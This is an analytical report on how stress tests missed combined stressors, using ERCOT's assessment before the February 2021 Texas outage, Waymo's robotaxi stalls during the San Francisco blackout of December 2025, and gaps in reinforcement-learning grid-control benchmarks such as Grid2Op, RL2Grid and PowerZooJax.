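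ERCOT introduced the low-wind scenario that season because the grid had come to depend more on renewable energy, according to *ERCOT Analyzes Electric Supply For Upcoming Fall And Winter Seasons* (2020), Corridor News' copy of ERCOT's announcement. But ERCOT tested low wind only with expected demand and typical outages.

One mass of cold air can cause extreme demand, extreme outages and low wind, so the combination in the fifth row can be much more likely than it would be if the three were independent. Suppose extreme demand has a 1 in 10 chance, and extreme outages and low wind each have a 1 in 20 chance. If they were independent, all three would coincide once in 4,000 winters, which would be an argument for leaving the row out. But if extreme outages had a 1 in 2 chance in a winter with extreme demand, and low wind then had a 1 in 5 chance, they would coincide once in 100 winters. The first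 calculation is only a rough illustration, since the percentages refer to different sets of hours and ERCOT's assessment attached no probabilities to its scenarios. The 1 in 2 and 1 in 5 chances are invented, but they are not implausible for a southern grid in an ice storm.

NERC seems to have combined more stressors. The Texas page of its *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) lists extreme demand, gas shortages and low wind among the assumptions of its risk scenario, and NERC's method applies such adjustments cumulatively. The page warns that emergency measures might be necessary under extreme conditions, but its first highlight is that ERCOT "anticipates no reliability issues for the upcoming winter season".

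The missing row therefore probably would not have changed much by itself. ERCOT's worst published scenario was already below its own 2,300 MW threshold. MISO, which runs a neighbouring grid, published a scenario with a shortage of 5,591 MW, yet still expected to have adequate resources. Both organisations treated their severe scenarios as background information and based their conclusions on the expected winter. Adding scenarios to a test suite does little unless someone has decided in advance what should happen when the system fails one.

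### Stressors that were set too mild

The missing combination explains only part of the gap between the assessment and the event. The fifth row shows a shortage of about 3,900 MW, and the operators had to cut five times that much load.

Demand was far higher than the assessment's extreme. FERC and NERC estimate that it would have reached 76,819 MW on 15 February without load shedding and other measures to reduce it, 14% above the extreme forecast. Put that figure into the assessment's own arithmetic and another 9,611 MW disappears from every scenario with extreme demand:

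- With typical outages and typical wind, 5,892 − 9,611 = −3,719 MW.
- With extreme outages and typical wind, 1,352 − 9,611 = −8,259 MW.
- With extreme outages and low wind, −3,927 − 9,611 = −13,538 MW.

In the first line, demand is the only severe stressor, and the shortage is almost as large as in the row that ERCOT left out. ERCOT would therefore have found about as large a shortage by using a realistic value for demand alone as by including the missing combination.

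ERCOT derived its extreme forecast from past winters, most of which were mild. FERC and NERC point out that demand in the South rises steeply on days cold enough for electric backup heaters to switch on, and mild winters have few such days. They recommend basing extreme forecasts on the winters that had severe cold. ERCOT's first assessment after the outage raised its most extreme demand forecast to 72,772 MW. S&P Global (2021) noted that this was still below the estimated demand for February 2021.

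Outages exceeded the assumed extreme by even more, but it is hard to say by exactly how much because the available figures count wind differently. The 34,000 MW average is measured against expected capacity, which counts a 100 MW wind farm as perhaps 20 MW. The peak of 47,744 MW of unavailable generation in Texas is measured against nameplate capacity, which counts the full 100 MW. The assessment's 13,953 MW leaves out wind farm outages, which are included in its estimate of wind output instead. Subtracting one of these figures from another is therefore meaningless, and adding low wind to the 34,000 MW would count some wind farms twice. Still, the assessment's estimate of output from all the wind farms together was only 7,070 MW, so the treatment of wind can hardly explain most of the gap.

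ERCOT estimated wind more accurately than the other stressors. Its low-wind scenario assumed 1,791 MW of output. Actual output averaged 3,100 MW over the three days of load shedding but dropped to about 500 MW at one point.

The assessment could not express that difference because it gave each stressor a single number for one hour. It checked whether enough generation would exist but left out the sequence of events an operator would have to handle, including the order of failures and frozen plants that stayed out for days. It also counted gas plants in full, whether or not they had secure fuel, unless a scenario removed them.

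Later assessments combined more stressors. ERCOT's worst scenario for the winter of 2022–23 included high demand, extreme outages, additional outages like those of February 2021 and extremely low wind. ERCOT reduced the assumed outages to allow for better-protected plants. It excluded the outages of late February 2021 from its base scenario, which is reasonable for estimating a typical winter, but anyone who estimated a 95th percentile from the same trimmed record would repeat the original mistake.

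### Was it foreseeable?

Cold weather had endangered grids in or near Texas three times in the previous ten years. In February 2011, frozen equipment and fuel shortages led to more than seven hours of load shedding in Texas. The polar vortex of January 2014, which took so many of PJM's generators offline, also affected Texas. In January 2018, the south-central grids avoided load shedding, but investigators found that the loss of one more large generator could have forced MISO to cut off customers.

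Each event produced recommendations that seem relevant to the 2021 outage. The 2011 report recommended that utilities review which gas facilities they should treat as critical, which addresses the dependence of gas and electricity on each other. After 2014, NERC asked for winter assessments with stress cases for the loss of varying amounts of gas-fired generation. The report on 2018 called for planners to study more extreme scenarios that included known cold-weather outages. Yet more than 40% of the plant owners and operators questioned in Texas and the southern part of MISO said they had not adopted specific recommendations from the 2011 report or from NERC's guideline on winter preparation. Jeff Dennis of Advanced Energy Economy, an industry group, told Utility Dive (2021) that these could no longer be thought of as black swan events.

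Older weather records support Dennis. FERC and NERC note that temperatures in the Houston area were lower in December 1989 than in February 2021. *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* (2021) ran 71 years of weather through a model of the present power system. It found eight cold periods besides 2021 that would have caused severe shortages, for a total of nine in 71 years, or about one every eight years. The estimate depends on how well the model predicts equipment failures from cold, and such predictions are difficult because so few severe freezes have hit the modern system.

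The same simulation gives ERCOT a partial defence. The 2021 shortage was the largest of the nine, partly because the frost was the longest in seven decades and its coldest hours fell at a time of day and week when demand was high. ERCOT also had some reason to believe that its plants were improving. It had inspected dozens each year since 2011, and frozen instruments had been causing less lost generation in cold weather. But the intervening cold spells were milder, so getting through them was little evidence that the plants could withstand a longer and deeper freeze.

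On balance, a serious shortage and the combination of stressors that caused it were foreseeable, but the shortage's full size was much less foreseeable. A planner in 2020 who simulated the cold of 1989 with current demand and plant failures like those of 2011 would have found reason for alarm, even without predicting 20,000 MW of load shedding.

### Explanations that compete

People who agree on these facts still disagree about the main cause, but there is a strong case for blaming poor winter preparation. According to FERC and NERC, protecting instruments, their sensing lines and wind turbine blades against ice could have reduced failed generation in Texas by 67%. The gas industry would have had to make similar changes, since better-protected power plants still need fuel. A plant with both a frozen sensing line and an empty pipeline can't run until both problems are fixed.

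Others argue that market incentives explain why nobody had made these repairs. A power plant's owner pays for insulation now and recovers the cost only if severe cold arrives and the plant can sell power at very high prices. As the title of *Winterization of Texan power system infrastructure is profitable but risky* implies, such an investment can pay off on average and still be unattractive. FERC and NERC accepted part of this argument and recommended that owners have a chance to recover the cost of upgrades.

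Neighbouring grids with different market rules also lost much of their generation. At the worst moment for each, 39% of installed capacity was unavailable in Texas, 40% in MISO's southern region and 33% in the Southwest Power Pool, which covers states to the north. The peculiarities of the Texas market are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that plants failed. The neighbours shed far less load, about 3,400 MW between them, largely because they could import nearly 13,000 MW from places with milder weather, while Texas could import little more than 1,000 MW. Larger connections would have helped Texas, but partly at its neighbours' expense, as FERC and NERC acknowledge, because all three would have drawn on the same supply.

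Each of these explanations suggests a different stressor to include in a test. A test suite that included only frozen power plants would omit the gas shortage, and a controller could score well on it by relying on plants that had no fuel during the actual outage.

### The winter storm of January 2026

Texas came through the winter storm of January 2026 without a repeat of the 2021 blackouts. After those blackouts, a state law of June 2021 required power plants and important gas facilities to prepare for severe weather, and required regulators to designate the gas facilities that utilities should treat as critical. Revised national standards, in force since 2023, also require power plants to have cold-weather plans.

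One storm is not enough evidence to give these measures all the credit. The 2021 shortage was as large as it was because of how long the frost lasted and when its coldest hours came. A fair comparison of the two storms would therefore match the number of freezing hours, the amount of ice on turbines and wells, and the demand on the grid, as well as the lowest temperatures.

In its own outlook for that winter, which Electric Energy Online (2025) reported two months before the storm, NERC found enough generation across North America for a normal winter peak but warned that long cold spells over a wide area would be difficult. Demand had grown by 20,000 MW in a year, much faster than the generation available in winter. Running the weather of February 2021, hour by hour, through a model of the present grid and its gas supply would be a better way to find out whether Texas could now survive it.

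## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025: many robotaxis needing help at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's robotaxis can cross a junction with dark signals, but they sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe. That evening, requests came in faster than the helpers could answer them, and cars stood waiting in the road. The controller in this case was learned software in regular public service, whereas people had been running the grid in Texas.

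Most of the evidence comes from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments. Waymo was arguing against new rules and the city was arguing for them, so each had reason to choose facts that supported its position.

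### From noon to the next day

| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark. Waymo's cars keep carrying passengers without notable trouble | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car in the way, and firefighters have to move it | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Power fails at Waymo's own facilities, and the company starts calling cars back to the depot. Emergency dispatchers start phoning its hotline | Waymo, SFMTA |
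| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire unit. One is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up its efforts to park or recall cars | Waymo |
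| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city gets more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still out | Waymo |

The two accounts differ about the afternoon. A robotaxi blocked one fire crew at 2:20 p.m., so the harm began well before 5 p.m., even if the queue for helpers had not yet formed. Most of the fleet may still have been coping at that point, and that car may have stopped for some reason other than a dark signal. Waymo's filing does not explain why requests surged five hours after the first signals failed. Nightfall, Saturday evening traffic and spreading congestion are all possible causes.

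Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. The CPUC counts a stop when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. The cars made 1,593 such stops, nearly two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote after a city hearing in March that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car, though Waymo noted that some of these cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

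Waymo also cautioned that dark signals did not cause all 1,593 stops. Other drivers' erratic behaviour, congestion and routine hold-ups such as a busy merge caused some of them. Soon after the blackout, Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if all the stops had been at dark signals, the cars would have crossed more than three-quarters of those signals without a long wait.

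These figures leave out how long the stops lasted, so the 96% includes cars that drove on after two minutes and cars that drove on after forty. Waymo treats its detailed data on stops as confidential, so the city has had to rely on its own records. They contain 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes the true numbers were much higher, because its staff had more urgent work than filing reports.

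### The stressors that coincided

Several stressors had the power failure as a common cause, and some of them then made others worse.

- Dark signals led the cars to ask for help more often.
- Congestion slowed the cars, and also anyone trying to reach a stranded one. The waiting cars then added to the congestion.
- Outages at Waymo's own facilities meant that it was already moving cars back through these streets from about 3 p.m.
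- Mobile networks failed too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars need a data link to reach the helpers, but Waymo did not mention network trouble in its filing, so it is unclear how much this mattered.

The city's dispatchers were also busier than usual, taking 3,978 emergency calls against a daily average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. The same dispatchers had to phone Waymo about stranded cars, making 31 calls to its hotline for first responders. Those calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold, and one took 53 minutes.

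At the March hearing, Waymo said that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. A likely reason is that the two jobs share staff, since Waymo counts the team that coordinates with emergency services among its remote helpers. If so, the surge that stranded cars in the road also made it harder for fire crews to get them moved.

### A queue for helpers

Remote helpers are a good backup when one car needs help, but a weaker one when many need it at once, because the whole fleet shares the same helpers. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis were unaffected by the outage, but Smart Cities Dive pointed out that Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers on board, so each car had its own backup.

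To see how a shared backup fails, suppose ten helpers each take an average of one minute per request, so together they can answer 10 a minute. The first two waits below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length.

- At 8 requests a minute, the average wait is about 12 seconds.
- At 9 a minute, it is about 40 seconds.
- At 14 a minute, the queue grows by four cars every minute. After five minutes, 20 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait two minutes. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 12 minutes.

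A 75% increase in requests, from 8 a minute to 14, makes the wait 60 times as long after half an hour.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If requests drop back to 8 a minute after half an hour, the helpers shorten the queue by only two cars a minute, so clearing it takes another hour. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended service. If requests had dropped back after five minutes instead, the queue would have cleared in another ten. This arithmetic supports the view of Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems.

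Slow data links could start a queue with a much smaller surge. Suppose the ten helpers normally receive 7 requests a minute:

- Requests rise to 9 a minute: the helpers can answer 10, so they keep up.
- Poor connections stretch each request to 75 seconds: the helpers can answer only 8 a minute, but 7 arrive, so they keep up.
- Both happen together: 9 requests arrive each minute and the helpers can answer 8, so the queue grows for as long as this lasts.

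The number of helpers working that night is not public. The best first-hand figure is still Waymo's count of about 70 from 17 February 2026, or one helper for every 43 cars. At the hearing two weeks later, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of helpers to cars. If each request took a minute, 829 cars each sending a request every 12 minutes would fully occupy 70 helpers, even with no requests from other cities. A robotaxi in a blacked-out district can reach several dark traffic signals in 12 minutes.

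One helper for 43 cars may be enough on an ordinary day, because cars get confused at different times for unrelated reasons, and across a large fleet the total number of requests stays fairly steady. This argument resembles the one for the N-1 criterion, and it fails in the same way when a single event affects every car in a district.

A test of one car at one dark signal cannot reveal the problem, because the car stops, asks for confirmation, gets an answer within seconds and drives on. Testers could repeat this 7,000 times, one car after another, and record a pass every time. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they worked well in smaller outages. That experience was also misleading, presumably because those outages never produced more requests than the helpers could answer. To find the fault in advance, testers would have needed a scenario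 that specified the size of the outage, the number of cars inside it and the number of helpers on duty.

### Waymo's fixes

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can react sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the March hearing, Waymo said it was also giving hotline staff more training and had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

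Marking the region addresses the cause of the surge and would probably have prevented much of December's queue. It may also add risk, because the confirmation was a safety check. A car that requests it less often relies more on its own decisions, on streets where the signals are out and other drivers are behaving erratically. How much risk this adds depends on how often helpers used to tell a car to wait, and Waymo gave no figure for that in its filing.

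Both technical fixes also address only dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, cracked roads or crowds in the street. Marking a blackout would do little about those requests, an alert that counts questions about signals might not go off, and all the cars would still depend on one pool of helpers.

### Should companies have to prove they can handle an earthquake?

Koopman called the blackout an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. He argued in Insurance Journal (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake.

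San Francisco made a similar but more detailed request. It wants companies to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size, consult the city about them and revise them as the fleets grow. Companies would also have to test the plans with public agencies, in tabletop exercises and, if an agency requests it, on the road. The city had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

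Two weeks before the city filed these requests, Waymo had told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. It said its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals, it had already identified improvements, and it had an incident team on duty around the clock. It also opposed any standard for how quickly customer support must answer passengers, arguing that a company's staffing needs change as its fleet grows and its cars become able to resolve more problems without help.

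Waymo's argument is fairly convincing for a repeat of the same blackout but much weaker for an earthquake, because success at thousands of separate junctions is hardly any evidence of how the shared helpers would cope. The company is probably right that a fixed staffing rule would soon be out of date. But Koopman and the city were asking for evidence of performance, which a company could provide either by adding helpers or by building cars that need fewer. The harder problem for Koopman is what would count as proof. Nobody can stage an earthquake, so the evidence would have to come from simulations and exercises, and a company might pass those because they were too easy.

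### What regulators had decided by late 2026

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the CPUC decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Under rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. When local officials order cars out of an emergency zone, the companies have two minutes to clear it, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July.

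These limits deal directly with the 53-minute phone call. However, a company could meet them every day for a year and still miss them in a city-wide emergency, when its cars and the fire department compete for the same staff. Another of the new rules comes closer to what Koopman wanted. To get a permit, a company must submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. How much this requirement helps in emergencies like this one will depend on whether the DMV expects the operations section to cover a surge in requests from a whole fleet.

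The DMV can also limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it, and it has restricted Waymo over a matter unrelated to the blackout. In November, it ordered the company off California's freeways after incidents in construction zones, as KTVU reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

The CPUC has done less about blackouts. In May 2026 its staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August they approved the company's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout as an example. The staff set the objection aside in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) because they considered safe operation on the road the DMV's responsibility and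 broader policy a matter for the commission's rulemaking.

But the first decision proposed in that rulemaking, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), has no section on blackouts or emergency plans. It covers exemptions, suspended permits, disclosure of where and when cars operate, airports, and vehicles built without driver controls. The commission has since voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi services at airports, according to *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* (Hale, 2026). The vote suggests that the commission adopted the proposal in some form. The proposal keeps the rulemaking open, so the commission could still take up the city's request for tested emergency plans.

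Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's use of remote helpers. He is also working on legislation to restrict how companies use them.

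## What current evaluation suites leave out

Most emergencies in public test suites for learned controllers involve one stressor at a time, or several whose timing is unrelated. This is partly because rare combinations are hard to find by chance and too numerous to list. It is also partly deliberate, and the designers' reasons are better than the Texas and San Francisco cases might suggest.

### One line at a time

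*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers split the 2020 competition into two tracks. On the robustness track, a program called the opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. On the adaptability track, controllers faced a mix of renewable and conventional generation that they had not met in training. Neither track combined the two problems, although a real line can easily fail on a day when the wind is unusually strong.

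In the 2021 competition, each controller had to run a grid of 36 substations for 24 simulated weeks. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the organisers revised the opponent, which attacked at random times, about once a day on average, and put a line out of service for two to eight hours each time. It chose among ten lines and attacked heavily loaded ones more often, though it attacked no line more than four times as often as any other. This modestly links two stressors, because a line is more likely to fail when it is already carrying a lot of power.

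The organisers kept the rule "No multiple attacks" from the year before. They wanted the opponent to be unpredictable and equally aggressive towards every team. They also feared that a very aggressive opponent would turn the contest into an unrealistic game and discourage people from entering.

More than one line can still be out at once under the rule, because maintenance also takes lines out of service and overloaded lines disconnect automatically, and either can overlap with an attack. But the opponent can't disconnect two lines in the same minute, as a storm or a substation fault can.

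The short list of lines that can fail also makes the test easier to prepare for. In follow-up experiments, the organisers built an example controller that simulated the loss of each listed line in advance to see which losses would cause an overload. Nobody has such a list before a real storm. Competitors' controllers could also see the complete state of the grid at every step, whereas ERCOT's operators had outdated reserve figures in February 2021.

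### Several areas without a common cause

Grid2Op, the simulator used in the competitions, also includes an opponent that can attack several areas of the grid at once. According to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Opponent.geometricOpponentMultiArea*, it consists of a separate opponent for each area, each with its own list of lines and random seed. By default, each attacks about once every 24 hours, for four hours on average. The code does not record which competitions used this multi-area opponent. However, as van der Sar and colleagues describe them, none of the exercises that the winners of the 2023 competition used to prepare their controller involves losing two lines together. The winners worked out the best responses to an overload, to an attack on a line and to a possible attack on a line.

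The multi-area opponent produces many overlapping outages. Suppose a grid has three areas and each is under attack a sixth of the time, which is roughly what the default settings imply. All three are then under attack together for 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/216 of the time, or about 47 minutes a week. A controller tested this way regularly has to operate with three lines out.

Nothing in the code links the timing of the attacks, so they hardly ever begin together. A day has 288 five-minute steps. If attacks in each area begin at random, once a day on average, attacks begin in all three areas in the same step only once every 288 × 288 = 82,944 days on average, or about 227 years. A single severe storm could hit all three areas at once. The timing matters because a controller can rearrange the network after each loss when three lines fail hours apart, but not when they fail together.

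Each area's opponent also attacks only one line at a time, so it never disables two neighbouring lines in the same area at once, even though such lines are especially likely to share a cause of failure.

### Weather that affects only the lines

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot et al., 2025), developed with transmission operators, provides 39 standard control tasks on seven Grid2Op grids. Each run covers a month. Four of the grids have both scheduled maintenance and an opponent whose attacks "cause a random line to disconnect". On those four, a line can fail while another is out for maintenance, which makes RL2Grid one of the few suites with preconditioned emergencies. The paper describes no link between the two kinds of outage, so they apparently coincide by chance.

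RL2Grid mentions weather as one possible reason for the sudden disconnections, but also explains that Grid2Op's data on demand and generation represent ideal conditions. In such a simulation, an ice storm that brings down a line does not also raise demand for heating or freeze a power plant. A controller can therefore do well in RL2Grid without facing the combination that nearly blacked out Texas.

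RL2Grid's easier levels may also leave out actions that a compound emergency calls for. Some large substations can be rearranged in over 65,000 ways, so RL2Grid ranks a sample of actions by how long each keeps the grid running in normal conditions and includes only the best in the easier levels. An arrangement that helps only when two particular lines are out could rank low and be left out.

### Stress tests sorted by mechanism

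*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes one stressor per test an explicit principle. The suite has five tasks, ranging from bidding in an electricity market to running a data centre's private grid. Four have stress tests, grouped by the physical mechanism that changes, such as demand, renewable output, limits on lines and voltages, or backup generation. None of the tests, as described, combines two mechanisms.

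In one task, the controller decides which of 54 generators to run on a grid with 186 lines. The table shows the percentage of half-hour steps in which at least one line was overloaded. Two of the four controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, and the other two follow simple rules.

| Controller | Ordinary conditions | Demand up 15% | Line limits cut to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, rewarded only for low cost | 35.5 | 41.2 | 49.3 |
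| Rule: start the cheapest generators first | 12.4 | 16.8 | 33.7 |
| Learned, with penalties for breaking limits | 5.9 | 8.9 | 15.6 |
| Rule: keep every generator on | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Hot weather can cause both of these stressors at once, because people turn on their air conditioning and a power line in hot air can carry less before it overheats. The suite has no test of the two together, but simple arithmetic suggests that it would be much harder than either. Take a line that normally runs at 80% of its limit, and assume that its flow rises in proportion to demand:

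- Demand rises by 15%: 80% × 1.15 = 92% of the limit, so there is no overload.
- The limit falls to 85% of its usual value: 80% ÷ 0.85 = 94% of the new limit, so there is no overload.
- Both happen together: 80% × 1.15 ÷ 0.85 = 108% of the new limit, and the line is overloaded.

The same is true of every line that normally runs at 74% to 85% of its limit. A controller that keeps its busiest lines in that range would pass both of the suite's tests but fail on a hot afternoon.

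The data-centre task has a similar gap. One stress test reduces the capacity of the backup diesel generator, which matters most when the data centre is cut off from the main grid. The simulator can produce such an outage, but none of the suite's stress tests includes one.

### Software that can combine disturbances

Other suites already support joint tests. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks, mainly with simulated robots. A user can disturb what the controller observes, the action it takes or the environment around it, and can combine these disturbances. The paper's example is a robot with noisy sensors that also has to deal with human interference.

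The main experiments mostly applied one kind of disturbance at a time. With a simulated running robot, for instance, some runs added random noise to the observations and others added it to the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the controller had trained without any.

A few experiments change several conditions together. In one, a robot arm has to open a door whose distance and handle height vary in a correlated way. Both are features of the environment, so this is still easier than coping with bad measurements during a physical failure. Even when a suite can combine disturbances, somebody has to decide which combinations are worth running and publish the results. Otherwise, two controllers with the same score on the suite may differ greatly in how they handle those combinations.

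### What 1,000 random runs contain

Many testers hope that random scenarios will include the bad combinations if they run enough of them. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any one run, the probability that it occurs at least once in 1,000 runs is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 9.5%.

If a combination of rare stressors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each randomly generated scenario, a tester who runs 1,000 scenarios will miss it more than 90% of the time. The tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A competition with 24 scenarios has a 0.24% chance of including it.

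A test suite is much more likely to miss a combined emergency if it draws linked stressors independently. The two stressors described earlier each occur on 1% of days and coincide on 3 days in 1,000. If a scenario generator preserves that link, 1,000 simulated days have a 95% chance of including at least one day with both. If it draws them independently, the chance falls to 9.5%. Checking each stressor's frequency against historical records would not reveal the omission, because both frequencies could be correct.

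Computing time used to be a good reason for small samples, but it is becoming a weaker one. In the 2020 competition, a controller had up to 30 minutes for its 24 simulated weeks. At that pace, 30,000 weeks would take 26 days. PowerZooJax runs on a graphics processor and simulates thousands of copies of a grid in parallel. For the task with 54 generators, Pan and colleagues measured almost 54,000 steps a second, or about 1,100 day-long runs, so 30,000 runs would take less than half a minute. This speed comes partly from simplified power-flow equations, and a more realistic simulator would be slower. Extra speed is also of limited use if the scenario generator draws the stressors independently, because most of the additional runs will be ordinary days.

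### The number of combinations

Testers can also test the combinations one by one instead of sampling them at random. The number of ways to lose k lines out of n is n! / (k! (n − k)!), which grows quickly with both n and k.

| Lines that can fail | Single losses | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, the list in the 2021 competition | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 59, all the lines in that competition's grid | 59 | 1,711 | 32,509 |
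| 186, the largest grids in RL2Grid | 186 | 17,205 | 1,055,240 |

Test suites sometimes omit combinations that are few enough to test, as the top row shows. The 2021 organisers could have covered all 45 pairs of attackable lines with a few dozen extra scenarios, but they left out double attacks because they wanted a realistic and attractive contest.

At 1,100 runs a second, a computer could try all the triples in the bottom row in 16 minutes, provided that each triple needed only one run. But if each of the three lines can fail in any of the 48 half-hours of a day, the number of scenarios grows by a factor of 48³ = 110,592, and the same computer would need more than three years. Even then, it would have covered only one day's demand and weather, with no frozen generators or faulty measurements. Most of these scenarios would be harmless or nearly identical to others, so testers can do well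 with a small, carefully chosen selection, such as a covering array.

### Average scores

A suite can include a compound emergency and still give it almost no influence on the ranking. In the 2020 competition, a controller's final score was its average over the 24 scenarios. An immediate blackout scored −100, completing a scenario scored 80, and reducing operating costs as well could raise the score to 100. Compare two imaginary controllers:

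- The cautious one completes all 24 scenarios and saves nothing extra, for an average of 80.
- The thrifty one scores 90 in 23 scenarios and blacks out at once in the remaining one. Its average is (23 × 90 − 100) / 24 = 82.

An evaluation suite can rank the more economical of two controllers higher even if the one scenario it fails is the only one that combines several stressors. A grid company would surely prefer the controller that passes that scenario, because even a short blackout is expensive.

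Training has the same weakness, since reinforcement learning also maximises an average. Pan and colleagues partly address this by recording violations of safety limits separately from the reward, so that savings cannot hide them, but their main results are still averages over many runs. A short list of the worst runs and their conditions would make it easier to notice that a controller fails whenever two particular stressors coincide.

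### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test is saturated when nearly every controller gets full marks, so the score no longer separates good controllers from mediocre ones. This happened to Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, which studied whether a controller does better if a filter first corrects its estimates of demand. They trained five controllers and tested each in five scenarios of about ten days, using uncorrected, corrected and exact information about demand in separate runs, and the controllers survived to the end in all 75 runs.

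The corrected information still gave better results on finer measures, such as the number of steps with a heavily loaded line. But survival, which grid operators would care about most, did not help the comparison. The 75 runs are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because they contain only five distinct physical scenarios. If one scenario in ten were fatal, five random scenarios would all be harmless 59% of the time.

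A further test used random swings in demand that were 40% larger. That figure was chosen beforehand on separate runs that used only exact information, so it could not be tuned to favor the filter. Across ten scenarios with the same five controllers, 45 of 50 runs survived with uncorrected information, 48 with corrected information and 49 with exact information.

That was a reasonable way to rescue the comparison, but it tests a narrow kind of stress. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the harder test changed only the size of the demand swings and did not add network outages or make renewable output less certain. Testers who always respond to saturation by increasing the same stressor will learn which controllers tolerate ever larger demand swings. They could instead leave the swings at their usual size and disconnect a line during one of them, which might also reveal differences between the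 controllers and would be more like a real emergency.

One of the PowerZooJax tasks was saturated too. It has 12 batteries, solar installations and flexible loads on a local network. In ordinary conditions, voltages almost never left the permitted range, even when nobody controlled the devices. Doubling the solar capacity did not push any voltage above the range either. The controllers differed clearly on safety only after the researchers narrowed the range. Voltages then broke the limits in about 5 of 48 steps with the best learned controllers and in about 9 with no control. The narrower range made the test stricter, but it did not make conditions on the network any more severe.

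In the 2021 competition, the two best controllers each got through only 16 of the 24 weeks, although the opponent attacked one line at a time. Several of the failures came soon after an attack on a high-voltage line. Attacks on two lines at once would probably have made many more weeks unwinnable, and a week that every controller fails is as useless for ranking them as one that they all survive. It therefore made sense for the organisers to limit the opponent to single attacks in 2021, but there is less reason to keep that limit once controllers can cope with them.

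### The case for one stressor at a time

Single-stressor tests use few enough resources that engineers can repeat them after each software update. They are also easy to compare across laboratories, because "demand up 15%" means much the same to everyone. Two teams simulating "a severe winter storm" would make dozens of choices differently.

The greatest advantage of single-stressor tests is that they help engineers find the cause of a failure. In the table of overloads, the learned controller with penalties has more overloads under tighter line limits than under extra demand, while the reverse is true of the rule that keeps every generator on. This tells engineers which problem to work on for each controller. If every run had included both stressors, each controller would have a single overload figure, and engineers couldn't tell from it which stressor was responsible.

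Testing a controller against combined stressors is also of little use if it cannot handle each one alone. The learned controller with the lowest costs overloads a line in more than a third of all steps with no added stress, which is enough to reject it without testing compound emergencies. Gu and colleagues likewise found that current algorithms often fell short on difficult tasks under a single kind of disturbance.

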